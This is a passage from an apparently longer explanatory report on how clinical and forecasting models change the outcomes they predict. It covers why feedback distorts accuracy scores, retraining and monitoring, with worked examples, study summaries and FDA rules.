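| | Treatment does nothing | Prevents two thirds of events | Prevents all events |
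|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with low blood pressure | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Precision | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Recall | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% | 82.5% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The model's scores are lowest when treatment is most effective. In the last column, only the 25 patients whom the model missed develop low blood pressure, so the AUC is below the 0.5 of random guessing.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the more a model and its treatments improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

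*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows how far the scores can fall. It repeats a simulation first published in 2025, in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models*. The simulation uses a published model that uses hospital records to predict which ward patients will deteriorate.

1. When the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, the researchers changed the record to show one, with a probability that they chose.
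2. If that patient had gone on to have the bad outcome, they deleted it from the record, with a second probability that stood for the treatment's effectiveness.
3. They scored the model's original predictions against the altered records.

The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24 as the probability that doctors treat a flagged patient and the probability that the treatment works both approached 1. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all cutoffs, fell from 0.36 to 0.00. A real model's scores would fall less, because doctors don't treat every flagged patient and treatment doesn't always work. In a second simulation of a million patients with a very effective treatment, a rise of 16 percentage points in the treatment rate made recorded recall about 40% too low and recorded precision about 65% too low.

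There is less evidence from working hospitals. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and more often. Earlier research found that it reduced deaths and organ failure. TREWS therefore seems to have prevented some of the outcomes it predicted, but these findings don't show how much its measured accuracy fell as a result.

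### Retraining on the patients whom the model helped

Data teams often retrain a model on recent records when its scores fall. In a hypothetical hospital, every patient of a certain kind has a 40% risk of some complication, and a treatment lowers that risk to 20%. Doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. The team trains each version of the model on the previous period's records and validates it on a test set from that same period.

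| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in its training records | untreated | treated | untreated |
| Predicted risk | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Complication rate in its test set | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Mean squared error in validation | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| What doctors do once it is in use | treat everyone | treat no one | treat everyone |
| Complication rate in use | 20% | 40% | 20% |
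| Mean squared error in use | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Every version is perfectly calibrated in validation and wrong by 20 percentage points in use. Version 1 is wrong because doctors acted on its forecast and prevented half the complications. Version 2 accurately predicted a 20% risk for patients who get the treatment, but doctors read this as the risk without treatment and stopped treating, which made the forecast too low.

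Version 2 gets better validation scores than version 1, even though it leads to more harm. Its error is a third lower than version 1's was at validation, and when the team tests both on the latest records, version 2's error is 0.16 and version 1's is 0.20. Once version 2 is in use, 400 of every 1,000 patients have the complication, compared with 200 under version 1. The team then sees that version 2 underestimates risk, retrains again and gets the same forecast as version 1.

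Keeping the old records and adding the new ones doesn't stop the cycle. With equal numbers of patients from each period, version 2 would predict 30%, which is halfway between the two rates and isn't any patient's true risk. Since 30% isn't above the threshold, doctors stop treating. Version 3 predicts 33% and they start again, version 4 predicts 30%, and version 5 predicts 32%. The forecasts change little, while the complication rate keeps switching between 20% and 40%.

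### Where repeated updating leads

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this process for a general model. They write ρ₀(X) for the first score, which estimates the chance of a bad outcome Y for a patient with features X:

ρ₀(X) estimates E[Y | X].

Once doctors see that score, a model fitted to the new records estimates something else:

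ρ₁(X) estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀(X))].

The term do(ρ₀(X)) stands for computing the old score and giving it to people who can act on it. The new score is therefore correct only while the old one is in use, but the hospital switches the old one off when it installs the new one.

Liley and his co-authors compare this to flu vaccination. People get vaccinated because their estimated risk is high, the next estimate is much lower, and someone could conclude that vaccination is no longer necessary. The same can happen with a single risk factor. Suppose a score for emergency admissions correctly identifies a drug as dangerous, and doctors take patients off it. If an analyst then fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is, because many of the patients listed as taking it had stopped.

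For a patient with given features, each new score depends on the one before it:

ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁).

The function h gives the risk that remains after doctors have responded to a score. It slopes downward, because a higher score leads to more intervention and so to a lower risk. A downward-sloping h has exactly one point z₀ where h(z₀) = z₀, which means that the score correctly predicts the outcome it brings about. Liley and colleagues prove that the scores behave in one of two ways:

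- If the slope of h at z₀ is −1 or steeper, the scores never settle, unless they start exactly at z₀. They end up alternating between two values.
- If doctors' responses and their effects on risk are gentle enough, successive scores get closer and closer together.

The 40/20/30 example resembles the first case, although the theorem assumes smooth responses and a threshold creates a sudden jump. The second case arises if doctors instead adjust the intensity of treatment to the forecast, so that a 40% forecast brings full treatment and a 20% forecast brings half as much, with half the effect. Then h(z) = 0.4 − 0.5z, and successive versions predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, approaching 26.7%.

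A forecast of 26.7% is performatively stable, like the 75% forecast for the coin, so it is right both in validation and in use. But the lower forecast leads to less treatment, so about 267 of every 1,000 patients now have the complication, up from 200 under version 1. Whether that is a bad result depends on what the treatment costs. Liley and colleagues assume that the hospital wants to prevent as many bad outcomes as it can on a limited budget, and they show with a counterexample that the stable score doesn't generally achieve this.

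They also show that a method that fits better can score worse. If a hospital adopts a more accurate technique when it retrains, the new model may do worse on the recorded outcomes than the old one, and managers may reject it.

The theorem assumes that every version estimates its own period's risk exactly, so these results do not come from small samples or careless fitting. It also assumes, less realistically, that each period brings new patients of the same kind, that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way, and that intervention always lowers risk. In practice, doctors would remember that these patients used to do badly, and guidelines might require them to continue the treatment whatever the new score. A hospital is therefore more likely to drift towards treating fewer people than to swing between treating everyone and no one.

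### Simulated retraining on 130,000 admissions

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) tested retraining on real patient records in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. They simulated three situations using about 130,000 intensive care admissions from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

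1. A hospital uses a model that predicts death and keeps retraining it. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one, and simulated its use in the next by changing some correctly predicted deaths into survivals. They then retrained it and repeated the process.
2. A hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and later develops a new model to predict death. Some patients who would have died after a kidney injury now survive, which changes the new model's training data.
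3. A hospital uses both models at once, and acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition before anyone acts on the other.

The researchers varied how often a correct warning prevented the outcome, from 5% to 75% of the time. They set each model's cutoff to catch 90% of the bad outcomes and measured the model's specificity.

| | Specificity with no influence | 5% of correct warnings prevent the outcome | 50% prevent it |
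|---|---|---|---|
| Death model, after one retraining | 0.44 | 0.27 | not given |
| Death model, average over all retrainings | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| New death model after a kidney model | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

When specificity falls from 0.44 to 0.27, the model flags 730 of every 1,000 patients who would survive, up from 560. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 in the same comparison. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the published ranges for the specificity lost after one retraining as 9% to 39% in the first situation and 8% to 15% in the second.

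Retraining lowered the score here but restored it in the 40/20/30 example because the prevented outcomes were spread differently among patients. In the 40/20/30 hospital, everyone with the same forecast got the same treatment, so a new model could learn the new rate. Vaid and colleagues changed the outcomes of only some of the patients whom the model had correctly flagged. Very similar patients then had different outcomes for reasons that weren't in their records, so retraining could not recover the pattern.

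Two of the study's other findings do resemble the example. The retrained death model tended to underestimate risk, as version 2 did. Cutoffs that the researchers chose on current data also performed differently on the next period's patients, with both recall and specificity fluctuating widely.

Part of the loss may come from an extra assumption that staff neglect some patients because the model rated them safe. The researchers simulated this by changing the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly rated safe. To catch 90% of deaths, the model then has to lower its cutoff to reach some of these healthy-looking patients, which creates many false alarms. Vaid and his co-authors say that retraining harms the model even with little or no neglect, but the specificity figures in the table include the simulated neglect.

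The results for two simultaneous models depend even more on how the researchers set up the simulation. When doctors acted on 75% of correct predictions, 5,841 of the 23,053 kidney predictions and 6,962 of the death predictions became out of date before anyone used them. Measured accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. But the researchers counted every out-of-date prediction as a failure, even if it would have been correct, and that rule accounts for almost all of the fall. About a quarter of the kidney predictions were out of date, so the rule alone would lower accuracy for kidney injury from 0.45 to about 0.34.

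### Adding treatment as an input

One remedy is to record who received treatment and include it in the model. Lenert and his co-authors recommended modelling the outcome and the interventions together. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, adding a feature that marked patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction mostly restored the precision-recall score but not the specificity, and the retrained models relied too heavily on that feature. Removing those patients from the data instead left fewer examples of the bad outcome, and a hospital without good records of which predictions doctors had acted on might have to discard every patient the model had ever flagged.

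In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues responded to Lenert's article by arguing that modelling the interventions directly is not enough. Doctors usually treat the sickest patients and, like the judges deciding bail, may rely on signs that aren't in the records.

The 40% risk can be an average over two kinds of patient who look the same in the records. Half are sicker, with an untreated risk of 60%, and the other half have an untreated risk of 20%. Treatment halves both risks. Doctors can tell the two kinds apart at the bedside, and they treat four in five of the sicker patients but only one in five of the others.

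| | Treated | Had the complication | Untreated | Had the complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Less sick | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 130 (26%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

A model whose only input is treatment status learns the bottom row. It predicts a 28% risk without treatment, when the true average is 40%, and a 26% risk with treatment, when the true average is 20%. Both predictions match the records exactly, but they make the treatment look nearly useless. A doctor who applied the 30% threshold to the predicted risk without treatment would treat no one.

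If doctors had treated every sicker patient and nobody else, the complication rate would have been 30% with treatment and 20% without, so treatment would have appeared to raise the risk. Ansari and colleagues say this often happens in models that aren't built to estimate causes. Such a model predicts a higher risk for anyone who receives treatment, even though treatment lowers their risk, so adding treatment as an input can widen the gap between predictions and outcomes.

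Scoring the model only on untreated patients runs into the same problem. In the table, 28% of untreated patients had the complication, so a correct forecast of 40% would look too high. Feng and colleagues set out two conditions under which a hospital can still use untreated patients to detect that a model is getting worse:

- Among patients with the same forecast and the same recorded features, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
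- The decision may depend on unrecorded signs, but the resulting gap between untreated patients and all patients stays the same over time.

Under the second condition, the untreated rate is wrong by a constant amount, 12 points in the table, so a change in it still reflects a real change in risk. The condition fails if doctors change how they choose which patients to treat. If they came to trust the model so much that they treated a random half of the patients it flags instead of using their own judgement, the untreated rate would rise from 28% to 40% with no change in the patients or the model. Doctors' choices could easily change in this way, since clinicians' use of TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it.

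### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Sperrin and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide treatment should estimate a patient's risk without treatment and under each treatment doctors might choose. Researchers call this prediction under intervention. Doctors would see a risk of 40% without treatment and 20% with it, instead of a single forecast of 20% or 28%. The forecast without treatment stays at 40% however many patients doctors treat, so successful treatment would no longer push the next version's forecast below the threshold.

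If the hospital had recorded which patients were sicker, an analyst could get these figures from the table above in two ways. One is to average the untreated rates for the two kinds of patient, 60% and 20%, weighting each by that kind's share of all patients. The two kinds are equally common, so the result is 40%. The same calculation for treated patients gives (30% + 10%)/2, or 20%. This is a simple case of G-computation.

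The other way is inverse probability weighting, which weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. One in five sicker patients went untreated, so each of those 100 untreated patients counts five times. Four in five less sick patients went untreated, so each of those 400 counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of complications is 60 × 5 + 80 × 1.25 = 400 out of a weighted 1,000 patients, which is again 40%.

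Both methods assume that the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If the signs that doctors saw at the bedside are missing, the analyst is left with 28% and 26% and cannot detect the mistake from the data. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore say that such models should ideally learn from randomised trials, which assign treatment at random. They add that trials are slow and expensive, and that a model may be out of date by the time a trial ends.

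The methods also need both treated and untreated patients of every kind. In the 40/20/30 hospital, version 1 led doctors to treat everyone, so the latest records contain no untreated patients. An analyst could take the untreated risk from older records, but only by assuming that it hasn't changed since. Liley and colleagues suggest not calculating a score for a randomly chosen group in each period. This would keep providing the missing information, but those patients would lose any benefit the score brings.

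Ordinary retraining is safe when nobody acts on the predictions. Liley and colleagues give the example of a heart surgery score that doctors use to tell patients their prospects but not to decide whether to operate. According to Vaid and colleagues, a model that diagnoses a condition the patient already has is also less exposed, because treatment can't change a past diagnosis. Such a model can still distort the data for later models if it directs better care to the patients who look worst.

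### Two explanations for a falling score

A lower score can also mean that a model has stopped working. Vaid and colleagues mention a sepsis model that went out of use after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the patients it was scoring. The records can look the same in both cases. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of a complication, doctors treat everyone, and 20% of patients have the complication. The treatment may have halved the risk, or this year's patients may be healthier and have a 20% risk with or without treatment.

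The right response differs between the two cases. If the patients are healthier, retraining the model to predict 20% corrects a real error and spares 1,000 people a useless treatment. If the treatment was working, the same retraining removes their protection and doubles the number of complications. Both cases produce the same retrained model, with perfect calibration in validation. Liley and colleagues describe ordinary retraining as treating every error as though the world had changed, when the model's own success may have caused the error. The earlier table for interpreting a change in AUC has a similar ambiguity.

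Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If clinicians follow them closely while the model's accuracy falls, the fall could be a sign of success. But high adherence doesn't prove that the treatment works, since clinicians might follow the model just as closely while healthier patients recover on their own.

Counting complications is also inconclusive. Ansari and colleagues point out that an accurate model may not improve outcomes if doctors don't trust it or have no effective treatment, and that outcomes may improve because of the season or other changes in care. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) similarly conclude in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* that, without data on what the intervention does, scores from old records measure a model's benefit only under strong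 assumptions, or give only an upper limit on it.

A hospital with only these records would learn which explanation was right from the next period's complications, after its doctors had stopped the treatment.

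## Why monitoring against a baseline raises no alarm

Organisations that use a model usually also run software that recalculates the model's scores every week or month and compares them with a baseline, an earlier score or dataset that represents normal performance. If the scores are worse than the baseline by more than a set amount, the software alerts the data team.

Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, describe how Mayo Clinic monitors its Control Tower model, which uses 126 inputs to predict which inpatients need palliative care and makes about 80,000 predictions a day. Every Monday and Thursday, a member of the data team spends five to ten minutes comparing the last two weeks of data with the training data. If something looks wrong, the team warns clinical staff to use the scores with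 caution or not at all.

Monitoring against a baseline is good at finding broken databases and changes in the patient population. It works less well when people act on the model's predictions, and how it fails depends on the baseline.

### The launch score

The simplest baseline is the model's score from before anyone used it. Suppose a forecasting model has a typical error of 10 at launch, and the team gets an alert if the error reaches 11. The model slowly goes out of date, so its true error grows by 1.5% a month. Meanwhile people come to trust it, and reliance (α) rises from zero by 2 percentage points a month. Following a forecast shrinks its recorded error by a factor of 1 − α, so leaving out noise, the recorded error after t months is

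10 × 1.015^t × (1 − 0.02t).

| Month | Reliance | True error | Recorded error | Recorded change since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 3 | 6% | 10.5 | 9.8 | −2% |
| 6 | 12% | 10.9 | 9.6 | −4% |
| 9 | 18% | 11.4 | 9.4 | −6% |
| 12 | 24% | 12.0 | 9.1 | −9% |

The true error passes 11 in month 7, but the team sees the recorded error fall steadily for a year. If reliance then levels off at 24%, the recorded error starts to rise by 1.5% a month and passes 11 in month 25, so the alert comes 18 months late. By then the true error is 14.5, so the recorded error is still too low.

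The rates in the table are invented. At this rate of decay, the recorded error falls only if reliance initially grows by at least about 1.5 points a month. With slower growth, the recorded error would rise, but more slowly than the true error. Malik and Manzoor's estimate of about 15% for Zillow is a level of reliance, not a rate of growth, so it can't show how common the pattern in the table is.

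A team could also set an alert for a 10% fall in error. In the example, that alert would come in month 13 if reliance kept growing. But an unusually low error can also mean that recent cases were easier to predict, and few teams would treat it as a fault.

### A rolling window

Many teams compare the latest scores with recent ones, so that the baseline doesn't depend on old data. Suppose the team compares each month's error with the average of the previous three months and gets an alert if the error is 10% higher. In month 12 the recorded error is 9.1 and the average of the previous three months is 9.3, so there is no alert.

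After reliance levels off, each month's error stays about 3% above the average of the previous three months for as long as the decay continues, so this rule never produces an alert, however large the true error becomes. A rolling window has this weakness for any slow decay, with or without feedback. Feedback also makes the recent scores in the baseline too good.

If people stop following the forecast in month 13, the recorded error jumps from 9.1 to 12.1, 32% above the average of the previous three months, and the team gets an alert. The recorded error is correct that month for the first time since launch, but the monitoring history makes it look as if the model has just broken.

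### Control charts and running sums

A 10% rule is crude, and hospitals and factories have used better tools, such as control charts, for decades. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) explains how to apply them to models. A control chart plots a statistic over time, with limits marking its normal range. Some variation is unavoidable, and even a good blood-pressure forecast is sometimes off by a few points. A value outside the limits suggests that something has changed, so the team looks for the cause.

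Small, lasting changes can stay inside the limits for a long time. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, finds them sooner by adding up the deviations. In the twelve-month example, the team might add each month's error minus 10.2, which is the launch error plus a small allowance for noise, and reset the sum to zero whenever it goes negative:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + error_t − 10.2).

With an alarm limit of 2, the sum for the true error is 0 after the first month, then 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3, and it reaches 2.1 in month 6, one month before the 10% rule raises an alarm. The sum for the recorded error stays at zero throughout the first year because every deviation is negative. If reliance then levels off, this sum passes 2 in month 25, no sooner than the 10% rule raises an alarm.

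CUSUM charts work well if the outcomes are sound. Feng, Phillips and colleagues simulated a model whose blood pressure forecasts did not affect treatment. After the thirtieth patient, they changed how the inputs relate to later blood pressure, and the chart gave an alarm five patients later.

### Tests on the inputs

Outcomes often arrive late or cost too much to collect, so many monitoring systems check only the inputs and the predictions. Mayo Clinic's platform, for example, runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each continuous input and on the predicted probabilities. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the last two weeks of data and the training data. The platform also tracks missing values and the number of predictions a day.

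These tests have found real faults. Results for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, were gradually disappearing from the model's inputs, and the team traced the decline to a new laboratory code that the model's software didn't recognise.

A feedback loop can leave a model's inputs unchanged. A home has the same number of bedrooms even if an online estimate influences what the buyer pays. If nobody has retrained the model, its predictions for the same homes are also unchanged. A test that uses only inputs and predictions therefore can't detect that sale prices have moved toward the forecasts. It might raise an alarm if past outcomes are among the inputs, as when a price model uses a home's last sale price.

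Another kind of test checks whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. It could detect the loop, because the average price of homes with the same features moves toward the model's forecast for them, but it would not identify the cause. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes performativity as a shift in the data that results from deploying the model. A team that sees such a shift will usually look for an outside cause. Feng, Phillips and colleagues advise that a lasting change of this kind will probably require a model update. Here, an update would train the model on the prices it had influenced.

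The Mayo team planned to include such a test but ran out of time, because it required a separate system for collecting outcomes. The outcome was whether the patient received palliative care. The palliative care staff see the model's scores, so a high score probably makes a consultation more likely, and the test would have counted some of the resulting consultations as correct predictions.

### A naive forecast

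The team can recalculate a naive baseline forecast, such as the average outcome, on the same recent records. Doing so reveals one of the loop's effects, a narrower range of outcomes, as it did in the blood-sugar clinic.

Comparing the model's error with a naive forecast's is misleading when people follow the model's forecast. With the clinic's starting figures and 40% reliance, the model's error drops from 80% of the naive forecast's error to 62%, so the model appears to have gained skill.

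Even useless forecasts would pass this test if reliance were high enough. Suppose a website publishes random numbers with the same average and spread as the outcomes. Nobody follows them at first, and their typical error is 14.1, compared with 10 for the naive forecast. At 50% reliance, both errors are 7.1, and beyond that the random numbers have the smaller error.

### A challenger model

Teams often test a possible replacement (the challenger) before they retire the current model (the incumbent). The challenger usually runs in "shadow mode", where the software stores its forecasts but nobody sees them. The team then scores both models on the same outcomes, even though only the incumbent influenced them.

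In the earlier formula for home sales, without the noise, the sale price is p = (1 − α)v + αz, where z is now the incumbent's forecast. The challenger is perfect, so it forecasts exactly v. The recorded errors are

incumbent: |z − p| = (1 − α)|v − z|

challenger: |v − p| = α|v − z|.

The perfect challenger therefore scores worse than the incumbent once reliance passes one half. The table uses the home that would have sold for $400,000 and an incumbent forecast of $440,000.

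| Reliance on the incumbent | Sale price | Incumbent's recorded error | Perfect challenger's recorded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $406,000 | $34,000 | $6,000 |
| 50% | $420,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 70% | $428,000 | $12,000 | $28,000 |

Real challengers aren't perfect, and they lose at much lower levels of reliance. Let r be the challenger's true typical error divided by the incumbent's. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the challenger's recorded squared error, as a share of the incumbent's true squared error, is r² + α². The incumbent's is (1 − α)². The challenger wins only if

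r² < 1 − 2α.

A challenger with half the incumbent's true error looks worse than the incumbent once reliance exceeds 37.5%. If its true error is only 10% smaller, it looks worse once reliance exceeds 9.5%. Malik and Manzoor estimated 15% reliance for Zillow, and at that level a challenger would need a true error at least 16% smaller than the incumbent's to look better. They put reliance at about 50% for the cheapest homes, where even a perfect model would only tie with the incumbent.

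In month 12 of the twelve-month example, the team might test a fresh model that is as good as the incumbent was at launch. The fresh model's true error is 10 and the incumbent's is 12. However, the recorded errors are 10.4 for the fresh model and 9.1 for the incumbent, so the team keeps the worse model.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- People see only the incumbent's forecasts.
- Reliance is the same in every case. If people ignore forecasts that look absurd, the incumbent's largest errors stay in the records and the challenger does better.
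- Any noise in the prices is unrelated to both forecasts. It then adds the same amount to both squared errors and doesn't change which model wins.
- The two models' errors are unrelated. Models often share training data and make similar mistakes, which helps the challenger, because prices have moved toward the shared mistakes too. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the challenger with a 10% smaller error wins until reliance reaches about 34%.

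A challenger trained on recent sales has a further advantage over the perfect one. If it learns to forecast the influenced price of $420,000 in the 50% row, its recorded error is zero but its true error is $20,000. Replacing the incumbent, whose true error is $40,000, would still be an improvement, but a three-way test would rank the challenger above the perfect model.

### Watching only the untreated patients

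In medicine, a team can try to avoid the problem by scoring the model only on patients who didn't get the extra treatment, since the treatment can't have changed their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can produce false alarms. It is the published version of the study that set out two conditions for using untreated patients.

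Suppose a model sorts 300 patients into three equal groups, with risks of a complication of 10%, 40% and 90%. These risks are exactly right, and the model flags anyone above 50%. Its error rate is 10% in the low-risk group, 40% in the middle group and 10% in the high-risk group.

At first, doctors ignore the model and treat a fifth of each risk group. Of the 240 untreated patients, 48 have a wrong prediction, an error rate of 20%. Later, doctors trust the model and treat everyone in the high-risk group and nobody else. Now 50 of the 200 untreated patients have a wrong prediction, so the error rate has risen to 25%, although the patients and the model are the same. If doctors then also treat the middle group, the rate falls to 10%.

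The overall error rate depends on which patients remain untreated. The complication rate among untreated patients with the same forecast does not, provided that doctors choose whom to treat within that group without using other signs of risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the model's calibration, for example by checking whether 40% of the untreated patients with a 40% forecast still have the complication. They prove that ordinary methods for monitoring calibration work on untreated patients if treatment choices are unrelated to the risk patients would face without treatment, or if the gap between untreated patients and all patients is constant.

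They also designed a new chart, the score-based CUSUM. A patient's score is a statistical measure of how strongly, and in which direction, that patient's result suggests the model's calibration has changed. In the simplest case, it is the outcome minus the expected risk, so a patient with an expected risk of 10% contributes +0.9 if the complication occurs and −0.1 if it doesn't. These scores average zero as long as calibration hasn't changed.

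1. The team collects an initial batch of untreated patients, such as 200, and assumes that the model's calibration doesn't change during that time. It uses them to estimate how the predicted risk relates to the actual risk.
2. For each new untreated patient, the software calculates the score, using an estimate from earlier patients only.
3. The software adds up the scores from every possible starting date to the present and keeps the largest total, ignoring its sign.
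4. To set the limit, the software repeatedly makes up new outcomes for the same patients, as if nothing had changed. It chooses the limit so that only a set share of these imaginary histories, such as 10%, ever cross it.
5. If the real total crosses the limit, the team gets an alarm.

The limit changes as the mix of untreated patients changes. Recalculating it for the actual patients keeps growing trust in the model from causing false alarms by itself. The guarantee is approximate, and the chart gave too many false alarms in simulations with a small initial batch. The method also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome and that the formula linking predicted and actual risk has the right form. If the loop had already distorted the initial batch, the chart would treat the distortion as normal.

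### How trust weakens the chart

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated a model that became badly calibrated, mostly for the patients with the highest predicted risk. They varied how strongly doctors' treatment decisions followed the predictions by setting the odds of treatment equal to the predicted odds of the complication, raised to the power 0.01, 1 or 6. A patient with a predicted risk of 80% has predicted odds of 4 to 1, so the chance of treatment is about 50%, 80% or 99.98%, respectively.

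| Clinicians' trust | Chance that a patient with an 80% predicted risk goes untreated |
|---|---|
| Low | about 1 in 2 |
| Medium | 1 in 5 |
| High | about 1 in 4,100 |

The more doctors trusted the model, the longer the chart took to give an alarm. When trust was high, doctors treated nearly all the patients whose forecasts had gone wrong, so the chart left out their outcomes.

It still did better than the alternatives at low and medium trust, and at high trust it did about as well as a Bayesian method, which continually updates the probability that a change has occurred. A third method gave more weight to the rare untreated patients with high predicted risk. It never detected the change at high trust, even though it was given each patient's exact chance of treatment, which a real hospital wouldn't know.

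Trust matters less if the model also becomes wrong about low-risk patients. These patients rarely get treatment, so the chart includes many of them, and in another simulation the delay was about the same at every level of trust.

The chart is also less likely to detect a problem if doctors notice it first. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated doctors who began to give more weight to signs missing from the records, which breaks the condition that the gap stays constant. In the worst case, doctors did this at the moment the model became badly calibrated, and the chart's chance of detecting the change dropped by 30%. The researchers consider that timing unlikely.

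Retraining can also prevent a monitoring alarm. In simulations, a continually retrained model corrected itself after a small change before the chart gave an alarm. After a large change, it adapted too slowly, and the alarm came about as soon as it would have without retraining. This is good news if the retraining data are sound. The simulated data met the chart's conditions, but real treatment records may not.

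### Nausea after surgery

The researchers also tested the chart on real records of 2,434 patients from the University of California, San Francisco. Many patients feel sick or vomit after an anaesthetic, and anaesthetists can give them preventive drugs. The researchers trained a model on operations from January 2018 to May 2019, used the next 200 patients as the initial batch, and started the chart in mid-December 2019. They counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-sickness drugs.

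Both the score-based chart and the Bayesian method raised an alarm in late 2020. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues suggest three possible causes. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave the drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and COVID-19 infection may have affected patients' health. The first is a problem for the method, because a change in how anaesthetists choose patients for treatment could shift the untreated group's nausea rate even if nobody's risk had changed.

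In a second run, the researchers retrained the model after every ten patients and started the chart in October 2020. The chart gave no alarm, and the model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the model was weak even at its best. The study applied the model to past records, so the anaesthetists weren't acting on its predictions. The study therefore tests whether the chart can detect a change when treatment hides some outcomes, but not whether it can detect one in a feedback loop.

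### Choosing what to monitor

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for monitoring a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can book a follow-up appointment for anyone at high risk. If they do so because of the prediction, the recorded precision is too low, and the recorded share of unflagged patients who stay well is too high.

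The researchers simulated an unadjusted chart of these two figures and six alternatives that allow for clinicians' responses. The true risk changed after 500 patients, and they recorded how soon each chart gave an alarm. The unadjusted chart was the fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because precision had already dropped when clinicians started using the model, which put the chart closer to its limit before the risk changed. In other simulations, where the change affected fewer patients, it was sometimes among the slowest.

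Checking whether the model was overconfident in any group of patients worked best in every setting. This method compares each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient received, so it does not need an estimate of how likely that treatment was. Randomising who got the follow-up appointment helped only when the change affected patients who received one, because few patients did in ordinary practice and randomisation added more. However, an alarm may mean only that the model was badly calibrated for a small group from the start.

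### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

The main American rules mostly concern predictive performance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the draft recommends how and when companies should describe their plans for monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale. The draft is nonbinding and was still unfinished in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finalising it a priority for the coming 12 months.

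The FDA has finalized its advice on model updates. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists future changes to a model and how the company will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says companies must carry out the changes exactly as planned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a plan includes performance requirements for the changes, and the August 2025 guidance on what a plan should contain is nonbinding.

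A harmful update could pass a performance requirement if the company tests it on outcomes the model influenced. In the hospital that kept retraining its model, version 2 had a lower error than version 1 on the latest records, but it doubled the number of complications. Whether a real plan has this flaw depends on the test data the company specifies.

AI devices can reach the market without evidence that they help patients. Ashoo (2026), in *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested*, summarises a study by Abulibdeh and colleagues of every AI device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had links to prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on deaths, illness or readmissions. Ashoo adds that 82% used diagnostic accuracy as their main measure, probably meaning 28 of the 34 devices with trials. Accuracy is a more reasonable measure for purely diagnostic devices,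 which are less exposed to feedback.

The FDA is still deciding how to monitor devices in use. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, both before and after they go on sale. On December 3, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. Feng, Phillips and colleagues argued in 2022 that an independent body should do this work, because a company that monitors its own product has a conflict of interest. An independent monitor would still need outcomes that the device hadn't influenced.

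The European Medicines Agency mainly regulates medicines, and other bodies certify most medical devices in Europe, although Feng, Phillips and colleagues say the agency's policies already required device makers to plan for changes and monitor their products after sale. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting research on clinical prediction models, covers the model and its predictive performance. It doesn't require researchers to test whether using the model improves patients' health, or set rules for monitoring a model in use.

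## Tests that separate forecasting skill from self-made accuracy

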